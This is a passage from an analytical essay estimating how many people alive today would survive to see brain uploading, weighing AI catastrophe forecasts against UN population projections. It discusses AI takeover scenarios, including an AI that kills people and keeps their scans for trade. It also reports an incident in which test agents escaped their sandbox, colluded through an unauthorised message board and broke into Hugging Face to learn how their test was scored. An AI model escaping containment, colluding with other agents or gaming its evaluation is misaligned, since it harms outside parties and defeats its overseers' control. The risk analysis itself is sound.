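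Surviving AI systems could supply some of the missing knowledge if they were safe to use and somebody could keep them running. Graphics processors last five to seven years, so survivors would have about that long to get help from the AI systems. People already uploaded would face the same deadline. Their operators could save the data on disks and, if the disks lasted, restart the uploads once someone had learned to make chips again.

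The people most likely to survive would often be the least able to rebuild. A pandemic or nuclear war would probably kill a smaller share of people in remote farming communities than in the big cities where most brain researchers and chip engineers live. If rebuilding took 50 years, someone who was 40 when disaster struck would have to live to 90, with much worse medicine than today's, to see it finished.

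### Might an AI keep people as scans?

If an AI took over, survivors might not need to rebuild anything, because the AI could do the uploading. It might even prefer uploads to living people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humanity only as uploads could take around a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving the Earth could take up to a billionth.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI scans people. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, an essay that the brain preservation company Nectome paid for, offers two reasons an AI might do this. It might be curious about its own history, as a very rich person might keep a great-grandmother's notes, or it might sell the stored people to aliens who wanted to meet them. The essay places little hope in such stories. Soares expects everyone to die but finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

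Greenblatt's case that an AI would keep people alive relies somewhat more on trade than on kindness. He estimates about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He estimates about a 75% chance that trade would give it enough incentive to do so, provided that it takes such bargains seriously and nobody offers more for some other outcome. Some of these bargains would be with parties the AI could never meet, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

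David Matolcsi makes the most detailed proposal of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If a civilisation like ours builds a safe superintelligence and becomes enormously rich, it could simulate many worlds in which an AI has just taken over, and reward each simulated AI that leaves people alone. A real AI that had just taken over could not rule out that it was in such a simulation. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alive and free on Earth, and two for killing everyone but running their uploads in a virtual world.

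His prices make it possible to work out what the AI would do. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations, and suppose that it only wants planets and that uploads cost it almost nothing. Sparing living people gains it ten planets with probability p and costs it one, the Earth, with probability 1 − p. Uploading them gains it two planets with probability p. Sparing their bodies is the better deal if

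10p − (1 − p) > 2p, which means p > 1/9.

An AI that thought the chance was higher than about 11% would leave people alone, and one that thought it was lower would destroy their bodies and keep the uploads. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* is an open letter meant to influence such a calculation. It offers any AI that reads it early in its development several independent arguments for keeping people alive.

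Soares has several objections to plans like Matolcsi's. If humanity's chance of building a safe superintelligence is tiny, few rich civilisations will exist to run the simulations, so p will be tiny too. Civilisations that did build one might also prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that only a small minority of their citizens would have to contribute, and he promises to do so himself if he gets the chance. But an AI would have to believe this promise from people it had just defeated.

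Even if an AI were motivated by trade, the result might not be what people would call survival. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that stored scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers, including some who wanted people only as curiosities and preferred an untouched copy to one that had been living in a shelter. The AI could then leave everyone paused while it waited for an offer. Greenblatt accepts that a paused upload that never runs again is dead, but thinks running some would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. Soares worries that an AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might adjust them to its taste and end up with a facsimile.

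Consent also affects who counts as dead. Greenblatt's estimates do not count uploaded people as dead if they consented or would accept it after thinking it over, but do count those who would still object. The woman with the failing heart might be grateful for a scan she never agreed to. Her neighbour, who believes that an upload is only a copy, would count as dead. A devout person might consider being stored and traded worse than ordinary death.

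Scanning people after killing them also poses a practical problem. The AI would have to preserve each brain before the tissue decayed, even if it put off the scanning for centuries. If eight billion people died within a day and one machine could preserve ten brains in that time, the AI would need 800 million machines, already spread across every inhabited part of the world. An AI that killed people early, while it was still weak and saw resistance as a threat, would have far fewer, and most of its victims' brains would decay beyond recovery before it could reach them.

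## How likely is an AI-driven catastrophe before uploading?

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from less than one in ten thousand to more than 99%. Few were made with uploading in mind. Most stop at a round date such as 2100 or give no date, so it takes some arithmetic to apply them to the years before uploading arrives.

### The forecasting panels

The most useful current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years. They considered two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and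 physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The second row probably deserves more weight, since the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI is November 2030. In the rapid future, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so these experts expect AI to be the largest single danger of the century.

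The experts thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Even in the rapid-progress future, they thought a catastrophe by the same date was less than a tenth as likely. Their written reasons partly explain the gap. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to make governments act before anything killed 800 million people.

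Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is on geopolitical questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, so it may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast the year 2100.

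In 2022, superforecasters and experts answered an almost identical question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The median expert's estimates were 0.35%, 5% and 12%, which are close to what LEAP's experts now expect if progress is rapid, although the two panels had different members.

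The tournament also asked about extinction by 2100. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report median estimates of 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. Individual answers varied far more than these two medians. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero.

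Discussion did little to close the gap. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the questions that divided them. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of researchers' risk estimates took place in late 2023, when 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals took part. Grace and colleagues asked some of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Others received one of two variants. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the results in detail:

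| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, with no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI, with no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is a reason to be cautious about the others. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, yet its median estimate was twice as high, presumably because the question described how things might go wrong. Adding a 100-year limit to the first question hardly changed the answers. Either the researchers think almost any such disaster would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

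The choice of average matters as much as the choice of question. The median answer to the first question was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The mean is appropriate if each respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is better for a reader who suspects that the highest answers are mistakes.

AI researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, when about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, and neither figure measures the probability of a catastrophe.

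### Warnings and denials from individuals

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate is easier to use than most because it refers to the death of all humans and has a time frame, but it gives only a lower limit.

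Other well-known people have given similar figures for slightly different outcomes. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and up to 20% for Elon Musk. Amodei's figure is 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

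People in the field call an estimate of the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun has long argued that engineers will learn to build safe AI the same way they learned to build reliable jet engines.

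One person can give different estimates depending on whether they account for other people's views. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 50%. Hinton has said in an interview that his own judgement is above 50%, but that he usually gives 10–20% to allow for the views of people he respects.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support figures like Hubinger's and that the percentage lends them a false air of science. An expert in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise calls them a "gut feeling". That is fair, although a gut feeling from somebody who works on the systems every day is still worth something. (Shendruk also gives the date of Hubinger's forecast as 2030, when a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. The same 10% packed into about four years would mean more than twice the yearly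 danger.)

Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public when Hubinger wrote. But Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, risked hurting that sale by saying publicly that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Bengio and Hinton are not AI company employees with shares to sell.

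### Why the numbers differ so much

Estimates differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. In late 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. For 18 of the 24 risks, they saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. LEAP's estimate of 1% by 2030 is far lower, but its definition requires roughly 800 times as many deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the survey result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could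 kill millions". A reader could easily miss that financial losses alone could meet the survey's threshold.

Counting disempowerment together with death affects the estimates more. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked 59 AI safety leaders for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question did not mention AI, though most respondents presumably had it in mind. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The distinction matters here because disempowered people might still live to see uploading.

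Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a more precise answer in the discussion of that survey. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with his colleague Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt thinks that a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction, so the chance of a takeover that leads to extinction is

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

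Greenblatt's view could be accurately reported as either 35% or 9%. The estimate also covers the 300 years after a takeover, so some of the 9% risk falls in later centuries. Christiano made a similar distinction in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, and the chance that most people die in those years at 20%. Lists of p(doom) figures usually include only the 46%.

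The form of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. The tournament's researchers also surveyed college graduates about extinction from AI, and those who first saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others did. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's own participants, because the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to handling odds. It would be useful to know how much weaker, since even a hundredth of the effect would turn 5% into 0.0005% if it worked by simple division.

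Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. The main differences were that respondents chose from ranges and had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The audience had chosen to come and hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median of 89 people was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. After about an hour, it was in the 60–80% range. Among people who had known a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

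Professional surveys have a milder version of this problem. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, and people who think the idea is silly are more likely to ignore an invitation to discuss it. One participant in the discussion of the safety leaders' survey complained that the selection of attendees favoured a particular circle, whose memos the organisers had circulated beforehand. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but doubted the memos had much influence. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who think AI is too dangerous to build may avoid working on it. In the 2023 survey, only 15% of those invited took part. In the tournament, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

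Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking about extinction encourages people to take it seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. University College London researchers avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that long-term existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. But a researcher who worries most about something likely, such as fraud, can still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

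Much of the rest is real disagreement about what AI will be like. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool with no goals of its own, which people can control and switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the main arguments about AI safety. Field suggests that clearer explanations would help, but the lack of worry could instead explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary. About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. Low risk estimates based on that belief probably need revising now that forecasters expect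 AGI around 2030.

### No past cases to count

For some dangers, history supplies a starting point. In 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past century that had killed at least about a million people, a rate of 4% a year. The chance of at least one more in ten years is then

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ ≈ 0.335, or 33.5%.

The forecasters then adjusted this for better medicine and for people's tiredness with restrictions after COVID. The answer still depends on whether they count years or outbreaks. A pandemic killed that many people in 12 individual years, and putting 12% into the same formula would give 72%. Samotsvety noticed that those 12 years belonged to only four outbreaks.

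Nobody has built a superintelligence, so forecasters can't count how often one causes a catastrophe. They look instead for reference classes, groups of past events that seem similar. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of these, including disasters caused by new inventions and extinctions caused by asteroids. They give very different estimates, and no experiment can settle which class AI belongs to. Humanity has survived all its inventions so far, but this is reassuring only if superintelligence resembles them. That record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a species wiped out by an invention would not be around to count it.

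Forecasters will also have few chances to improve, because they won't get the daily feedback that weather forecasters do, and nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true. LEAP's questions about smaller disasters are more useful here, because some could resolve by 2031.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

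The break-in is good evidence for one step in the argument that AI is dangerous. Agents with an ordinary task found a harmful way to pursue it, cooperated in large numbers and got past the barriers a leading company had put around them. This happened only three years after the 2023 survey, in which 82% of researchers thought it likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals by 2043.

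It is much weaker evidence for the steps that lead to mass death. Nobody died, and METR did not find that the agents were trying to gain lasting power. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it credits software with human motives. The criticism is reasonable. An agent's motive may not matter to the victim of a break-in, but it helps predict what the agent will do next. An agent pursuing a test score has little reason to continue once the test is over, while one seeking control would have a strong reason to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios describes it, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

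Bayes' rule shows how much the incident should change a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if AI is heading for catastrophe ÷ chance of it if AI is not).

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks such a break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The break-in would raise their estimate to about 3%. With the same ratio, someone who began at 20% would go to about 43%. Someone who expected agents to break out of tests in either world would use a ratio close to one and hardly change their estimate. That may be why pessimists and sceptics could both watch the same incident and feel that they had been right.

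The break-in might even lower the danger by frightening companies and governments into better precautions. Some of LEAP's forecasters had expected early disasters to have this effect. LEAP's figures do not reflect the break-in, because the survey closed about a month earlier. A survey of US national security leaders in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* also closed before the break-in, and the report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the recent incidents would have influenced the answers.

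### From one date to another

To turn a forecast into a risk before uploading, one has to decide how the danger is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that it stays the same every year. If P is the chance of disaster over m years, the yearly rate r and the chance of disaster over n years are

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/m)

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − P)^(n/m).

The lower limit of Hubinger's forecast is a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. Metaculus's median date for a full human brain emulation is 2073, 47 years away. If the yearly risk stayed constant until then, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^4.7, or about 39%. If all the risk fell in the first decade, the total would still be 10%.

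The truth could lie between these. Suppose that the arrival of advanced AI carries a one-off risk of 8%, spread over the first ten years, and that every year also brings a risk of 0.2%. The total after ten years is again about 10%, but it grows slowly from then on:

| Uploading arrives | Same risk every year | All risk in the first decade | Mostly one-off, some every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
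| 2045 | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| 2073 | 39% | 10% | 16% |
| 2125 | 65% | 10% | 25% |

For an early date the choice hardly matters. For 2125, the neuroscientists' median, it changes the answer from 10% to 65%.

Assuming a constant annual risk can make a forecast for 2100 understate the danger before uploading arrives. The safety leaders' forecast of 25% by 2100 works out at 0.39% a year, which gives a 7% risk before an upload in 2045. If all the danger came in the next decade, people waiting for that upload would face the whole 25%. When the danger comes early like this, extending a short forecast at a constant rate exaggerates the later risk.

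### Which pattern fits AI?

Hubinger's own reasoning suggests a rate that changes over time. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about AI that may soon develop and improve itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. On this view, the danger is small this year, rises steeply when AI begins to do most AI research, and falls once people have either kept control of superintelligence or lost it. If they kept control, they would have a powerful tool for preventing later disasters.

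Other dangers would recur. A terrorist group could use AI to help make a disease in 2035 or in 2065, and war could break out in any year. AI companies keep releasing more capable systems, so the AI transition may be a series of transitions, each of which could go wrong. People could also live for decades after a takeover before it killed them.

LEAP's forecasts for three dates give a rough picture of how the risk changes over time. In the rapid scenario, the median expert's answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.22% until 2030, 0.21% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.11% from 2050 to 2100. The yearly risk roughly halves after 2050, and there is no sharp peak around 2030. However, these figures come from medians of separate answers, which can hide peaks that individual experts expect. If one expert expects a peak in 2029 and another in 2045, their combined forecast can look smooth.

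Uncertainty about the rate also makes a constant extrapolation too pessimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe every decade. The risk in the first decade is 10%, as before. But surviving that decade would be some evidence that AI is harmless, and the total risk by 2073 would be about 32% instead of 39%. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the first decade and a 90% chance that it never does, so the total stays at 10%. Since experts disagree about whether AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous, much of the risk probably comes early.

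The best guess therefore seems to be that most of the risk comes once, during the transition to AGI, and a smaller risk recurs each year afterwards, although nobody has the data to estimate the size of either. Almost all forecasters expect AGI before uploading, so earlier uploading would shorten people's exposure to the yearly risk, but they would still have to live through the transition.

The same arithmetic, applied to the main forecasts, gives the chance of each outcome before three possible dates for uploading. Where a source gives only one date, one end of the range assumes a constant risk and the other assumes that all the risk falls in the first decade. The figures for LEAP and the tournament assume a steady rate between the dates forecasters gave.

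| Forecast | Outcome | Before 2035 | Before 2045 | Before 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | A tenth of humanity dies | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment | 3–23% | 7–25% | 17–25% |
| Hubinger, lower limit | Extinction | 9% | 10–18% | 10–39% |

Hubinger's figures are higher than the LEAP experts' even though he is forecasting a much worse outcome. For an upload in 2045, the estimate depends far more on which forecaster one believes than on how the risk is spread over time. The 2022 superforecasters and Hubinger differ by a factor of at least 16, while the two extreme patterns of risk over time change Hubinger's figure by less than a factor of two.

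## How many people would be left when uploading arrives?

Many people will die of heart disease, cancer or old age before uploading arrives. To estimate how many more would miss it because of a catastrophe, we first count the people who would still be alive without one on four of the dates forecasters have suggested. Uploading could arrive in 2035 if superintelligence comes soon and brain research follows quickly. Schons's optimistic date for a generic emulation is about 2048, the Metaculus median for a full human emulation is 2073, and the neuroscientists' median is 2125.

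### A world without catastrophe

The United Nations' latest official report, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink slightly. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) lists the UN's projected births and deaths for every year to 2100, and the rates per thousand people. Dividing deaths by the death rate gives the population. In 2035, for example, 73.7 million deaths at 8.296 per thousand means 8.9 billion people.

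That total includes more than a billion people who are not yet born, so the number of survivors from today's population must be smaller. Everyone aged 25 or over in 2050 was already alive in 2025. The UN expects 3.25 billion people to be under 25 in 2050, according to *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024). Subtracting them from a total of 9.66 billion leaves 6.4 billion survivors of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025, or 78%. The UN also projects 3.36 billion births over the same 25 years, so about 97% of the children born in that time would still be alive at the end of it.

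The same survival rate gives estimates for 2035 and 2048. By 2073 the oldest people born after today would be 47, so the rate should be a little lower, and 96% seems a reasonable guess. The UN projects about 6.2 billion births between mid-2026 and mid-2073. If 5.9 billion of them are alive in 2073, the other 4.3 billion people in a population of 10.2 billion must already be alive today.

The UN's projections end in 2100, when it expects deaths to exceed births by 13 million and the gap to be widening by about 0.7 million a year. If that trend continued, the population would be about 9.6 billion in 2125. Anyone alive today who was still living then would be at least 98. *The Rise of Centenarians* (Chamie, 2026) gives the UN's figures for people aged 100 or more as 672,000 now, 2.6 million in 2050 and 18 million in 2100. Another 25 years of growth at the same pace would bring the number to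 nearly 50 million. That is probably an overestimate, since part of the earlier growth came from rising numbers of births.

| Year | World population | Today's living still alive | Share of today's living | Share if 1 in 40 died every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 2035 | 8.9 billion | 7.7 billion | 93% | 80% |
| 2048 | 9.6 billion | 6.7 billion | 81% | 57% |
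| 2073 | 10.2 billion | 4.3 billion | 52% | 30% |
| 2125 | about 9.6 billion | about 50 million | 0.6% | 8% |

On these figures, half of the people alive today should still be alive in about 2075. That is roughly ten years later than Bostrom's estimate of 40 remaining years on average would suggest. One reason is that his estimate starts from life expectancy at birth, which is lowered by deaths in early childhood, a risk that anyone who has reached 30 has already survived. Another is that the United Nations expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. If uploading arrives in 2073, a typical person alive today would live just long enough to see it, but about half of the 4.3 billion survivors would be 65 or over.

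### Why a constant death rate misleads

The last column of the table shows how many people would be left if the same fraction died every year. Bostrom uses a rate of 1 in 40 for life before superintelligence. After 99 years, in 2125, that leaves (1 − 1/40)⁹⁹, or about 8%, of the people alive today. That is 680 million people, nearly 38 times as many as the UN expects to be over 100 in 2100. The figure is so high because a constant rate ignores age. It implies that 8% of today's 30-year-olds would be alive at 129 and 8% of today's 80-year-olds at 179, although the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. An 8% survival rate is just about believable for babies born now, who would be 99.

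In the near future, a constant death rate errs in the other direction and overstates deaths. A yearly rate of one death for every 40 people would mean 207 million deaths this year, while the UN expects about 64 million. By 2035, it would mean almost 1.7 billion deaths among people alive today, while ordinary causes will probably have killed about 600 million. Real populations include many young people, who rarely die, so the number of survivors falls slowly for decades and then quickly as those people reach old age at about the same time.

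This has little effect on a calculation of average lifespans, but it badly distorts a count of the people alive on a particular date. For most of this century it overstates how many people would die waiting for uploading, and for a date like 2125 it counts as alive hundreds of millions of people who would almost certainly be dead.

### Adding the risk from AI

A catastrophe can take many forms, and each has its own probability and death toll. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the share of people it would kill, add up the results and take the total away from one:

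expected number alive = N × [1 − Σ(pᵢ × sᵢ)].

Here N is the number of people who would be alive without a catastrophe, pᵢ is the probability that outcome i happens before uploading arrives, and sᵢ is the share of people that outcome would kill. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum would count some deaths twice.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a separate 5% chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity. Then

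1 − (0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.875,

so on average 87.5% of the baseline would be alive. If uploading arrives in 2073, that is about 3.8 billion of today's living.

The 3.8 billion figure is an average of three possible outcomes in this example. There is an 85% chance that all 4.3 billion people are alive, a 5% chance that about 2.2 billion are, and a 10% chance that nobody is. A disaster that was certain to happen and killed exactly one person in eight would have the same average. It would be terrible, but there would still be hospitals, chip factories and a next generation, whereas the example includes a 10% chance of losing all of them. A government comparing two policies would need to see each outcome and its probability, since the average doesn't show how much of the danger is extinction.

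The average means that someone who would otherwise have lived to see uploading has an 87.5% chance of still doing so despite AI-driven risks. A person picked at random from those alive today has a 52% chance of not dying of ordinary causes before 2073. Multiplying the two gives that person about a 45% chance of living to see uploading.

Asking how many people will be alive when uploading arrives leaves out the futures that end in extinction, because uploading never arrives in them (unless an AI does it for its own purposes). In the example, 90% of futures remain, and their average population is 0.875 ÷ 0.9, or about 97% of the baseline. The average across all futures is 87.5%, and both figures are correct. The higher one describes the world that successful uploaders would see, and they might well conclude that the danger had never been serious. Someone deciding what to do in 2026 doesn't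 yet know which kind of future is coming and should use the lower one.

### Three cases

In the AGI-soon case, advanced AI arrives around 2030 and uploading in 2035. In the ordinary-pace case, nobody manages to build AGI, though lesser AI tools keep improving, and uploading arrives in 2073. In the long-halt case, governments stop advanced AI and keep it stopped, and uploading doesn't arrive until 2125.

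The risks below are illustrative, chosen to cover a wide range of opinion. For AGI soon, the low figure is a 2% chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity. The 2% is the LEAP experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe before 2035 if progress is rapid, and the death toll is a guess. The middle figure is the worked example above, and the high figure is a 40% chance of extinction plus a 20% chance that half of humanity dies. The other two cases have no AGI, but people could still use weaker AI to make a disease or fight a war. For both, the low, middle and high figures for the expected share of people killed each year until uploading arrives are 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.4%.

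| Case | Risk | Expected share killed | Today's living alive | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, uploading in 2035 | Low | 1% | 7.6 billion | 8.8 billion |
| | Middle | 12.5% | 6.8 billion | 7.8 billion |
| | High | 50% | 3.9 billion | 4.4 billion |
| No AGI, uploading in 2073 | Low | 0.5% | 4.3 billion | 10.2 billion |
| | Middle | 4.6% | 4.1 billion | 9.8 billion |
| | High | 17% | 3.6 billion | 8.5 billion |
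| Long halt, uploading in 2125 | Low | 1% | 50 million | 9.5 billion |
| | Middle | 9.4% | 45 million | 8.7 billion |
| | High | 33% | 34 million | 6.5 billion |

How many people alive today survive until uploading arrives depends mostly on the date. If AGI comes soon with a middle level of risk, 6.8 billion of them survive, far more than at the ordinary pace even if nothing goes wrong. The two scenarios leave the same number alive only if AI kills an expected 44% of people. At any level of risk, a long halt means that nearly everyone alive today dies before uploading arrives, because the halt lasts longer than their remaining lives.

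However, the 44% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that uploading without AGI arrives in 2073. If researchers could upload a person without AGI by 2048, about 6.7 billion people alive today would live to see it. Building AGI soon would then let more people reach uploading only if the share it was expected to kill were below about 13%, which is almost exactly the middle risk in the table. The comparison therefore depends as much on a disputed forecast about brain research as on the danger of AI. The 2048 date is very optimistic, but forecasts disagree too much to rely heavily on either threshold.

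The world has fewer people in 2035 than in 2073 even without a disaster, because fewer have been born by then. The fair way to compare the scenarios is therefore by the share of people killed rather than by total population. AGI soon has the highest share killed in the middle and high rows. It also carries a one-in-ten chance of extinction in the middle row and a four-in-ten chance in the high row.

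All these figures cover people alive when the first person is uploaded. Most of them would still have to wait for scanners and chips, and some would die waiting.

### Ordinary death compared with AI

By 2035, ordinary causes will probably have killed about 600 million of the people alive today. With the middle risk, AI would kill roughly another billion on average. The two death tolls would be equal if AI were expected to kill about 7.5% of people. Over the next nine years, ordinary causes are therefore the larger danger by the LEAP experts' estimates, but AI is the larger danger by Hubinger's.

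By 2073, however, ordinary causes would have killed about 4 billion of the people alive today. If a catastrophe killed everyone else the day before the first upload, it would kill the remaining 4.3 billion, only slightly more than ordinary causes had. By 2125, almost none of the people alive today would be left, even without a catastrophe.

This method slightly overstates ordinary deaths because it includes some people killed by catastrophes. For example, a war in 2050 might kill a 60-year-old man who would otherwise have died of natural causes in 2070. If uploading arrives in 2073, the formula counts his death as ordinary because he would have missed uploading anyway, even though the war shortened his life by twenty years. The later uploading arrives, the more catastrophe deaths are counted as ordinary.

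The UN expects about 4.2 billion deaths and 6.2 billion births between 2026 and 2073, so the world's population would grow by almost two billion. The total will be smaller than projected only if something causes extra deaths or fewer people are born than expected.

Populations once recovered from disasters because people had more children, but that might not happen again. If half of humanity died in 2035, about 4.4 billion people would remain, the same number as in 1980. The population will have taken 55 years to double from that level, starting with 28.7 births a year per thousand people. The UN projects only 15.2 for 2035. Unless the survivors chose to have much larger families, the population would not return to its earlier size.

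### If AI cures ageing first

Everything so far assumes that death rates will fall slowly, as they have in the past. Advanced AI might make them fall very fast, and then the date of the first upload would matter much less.

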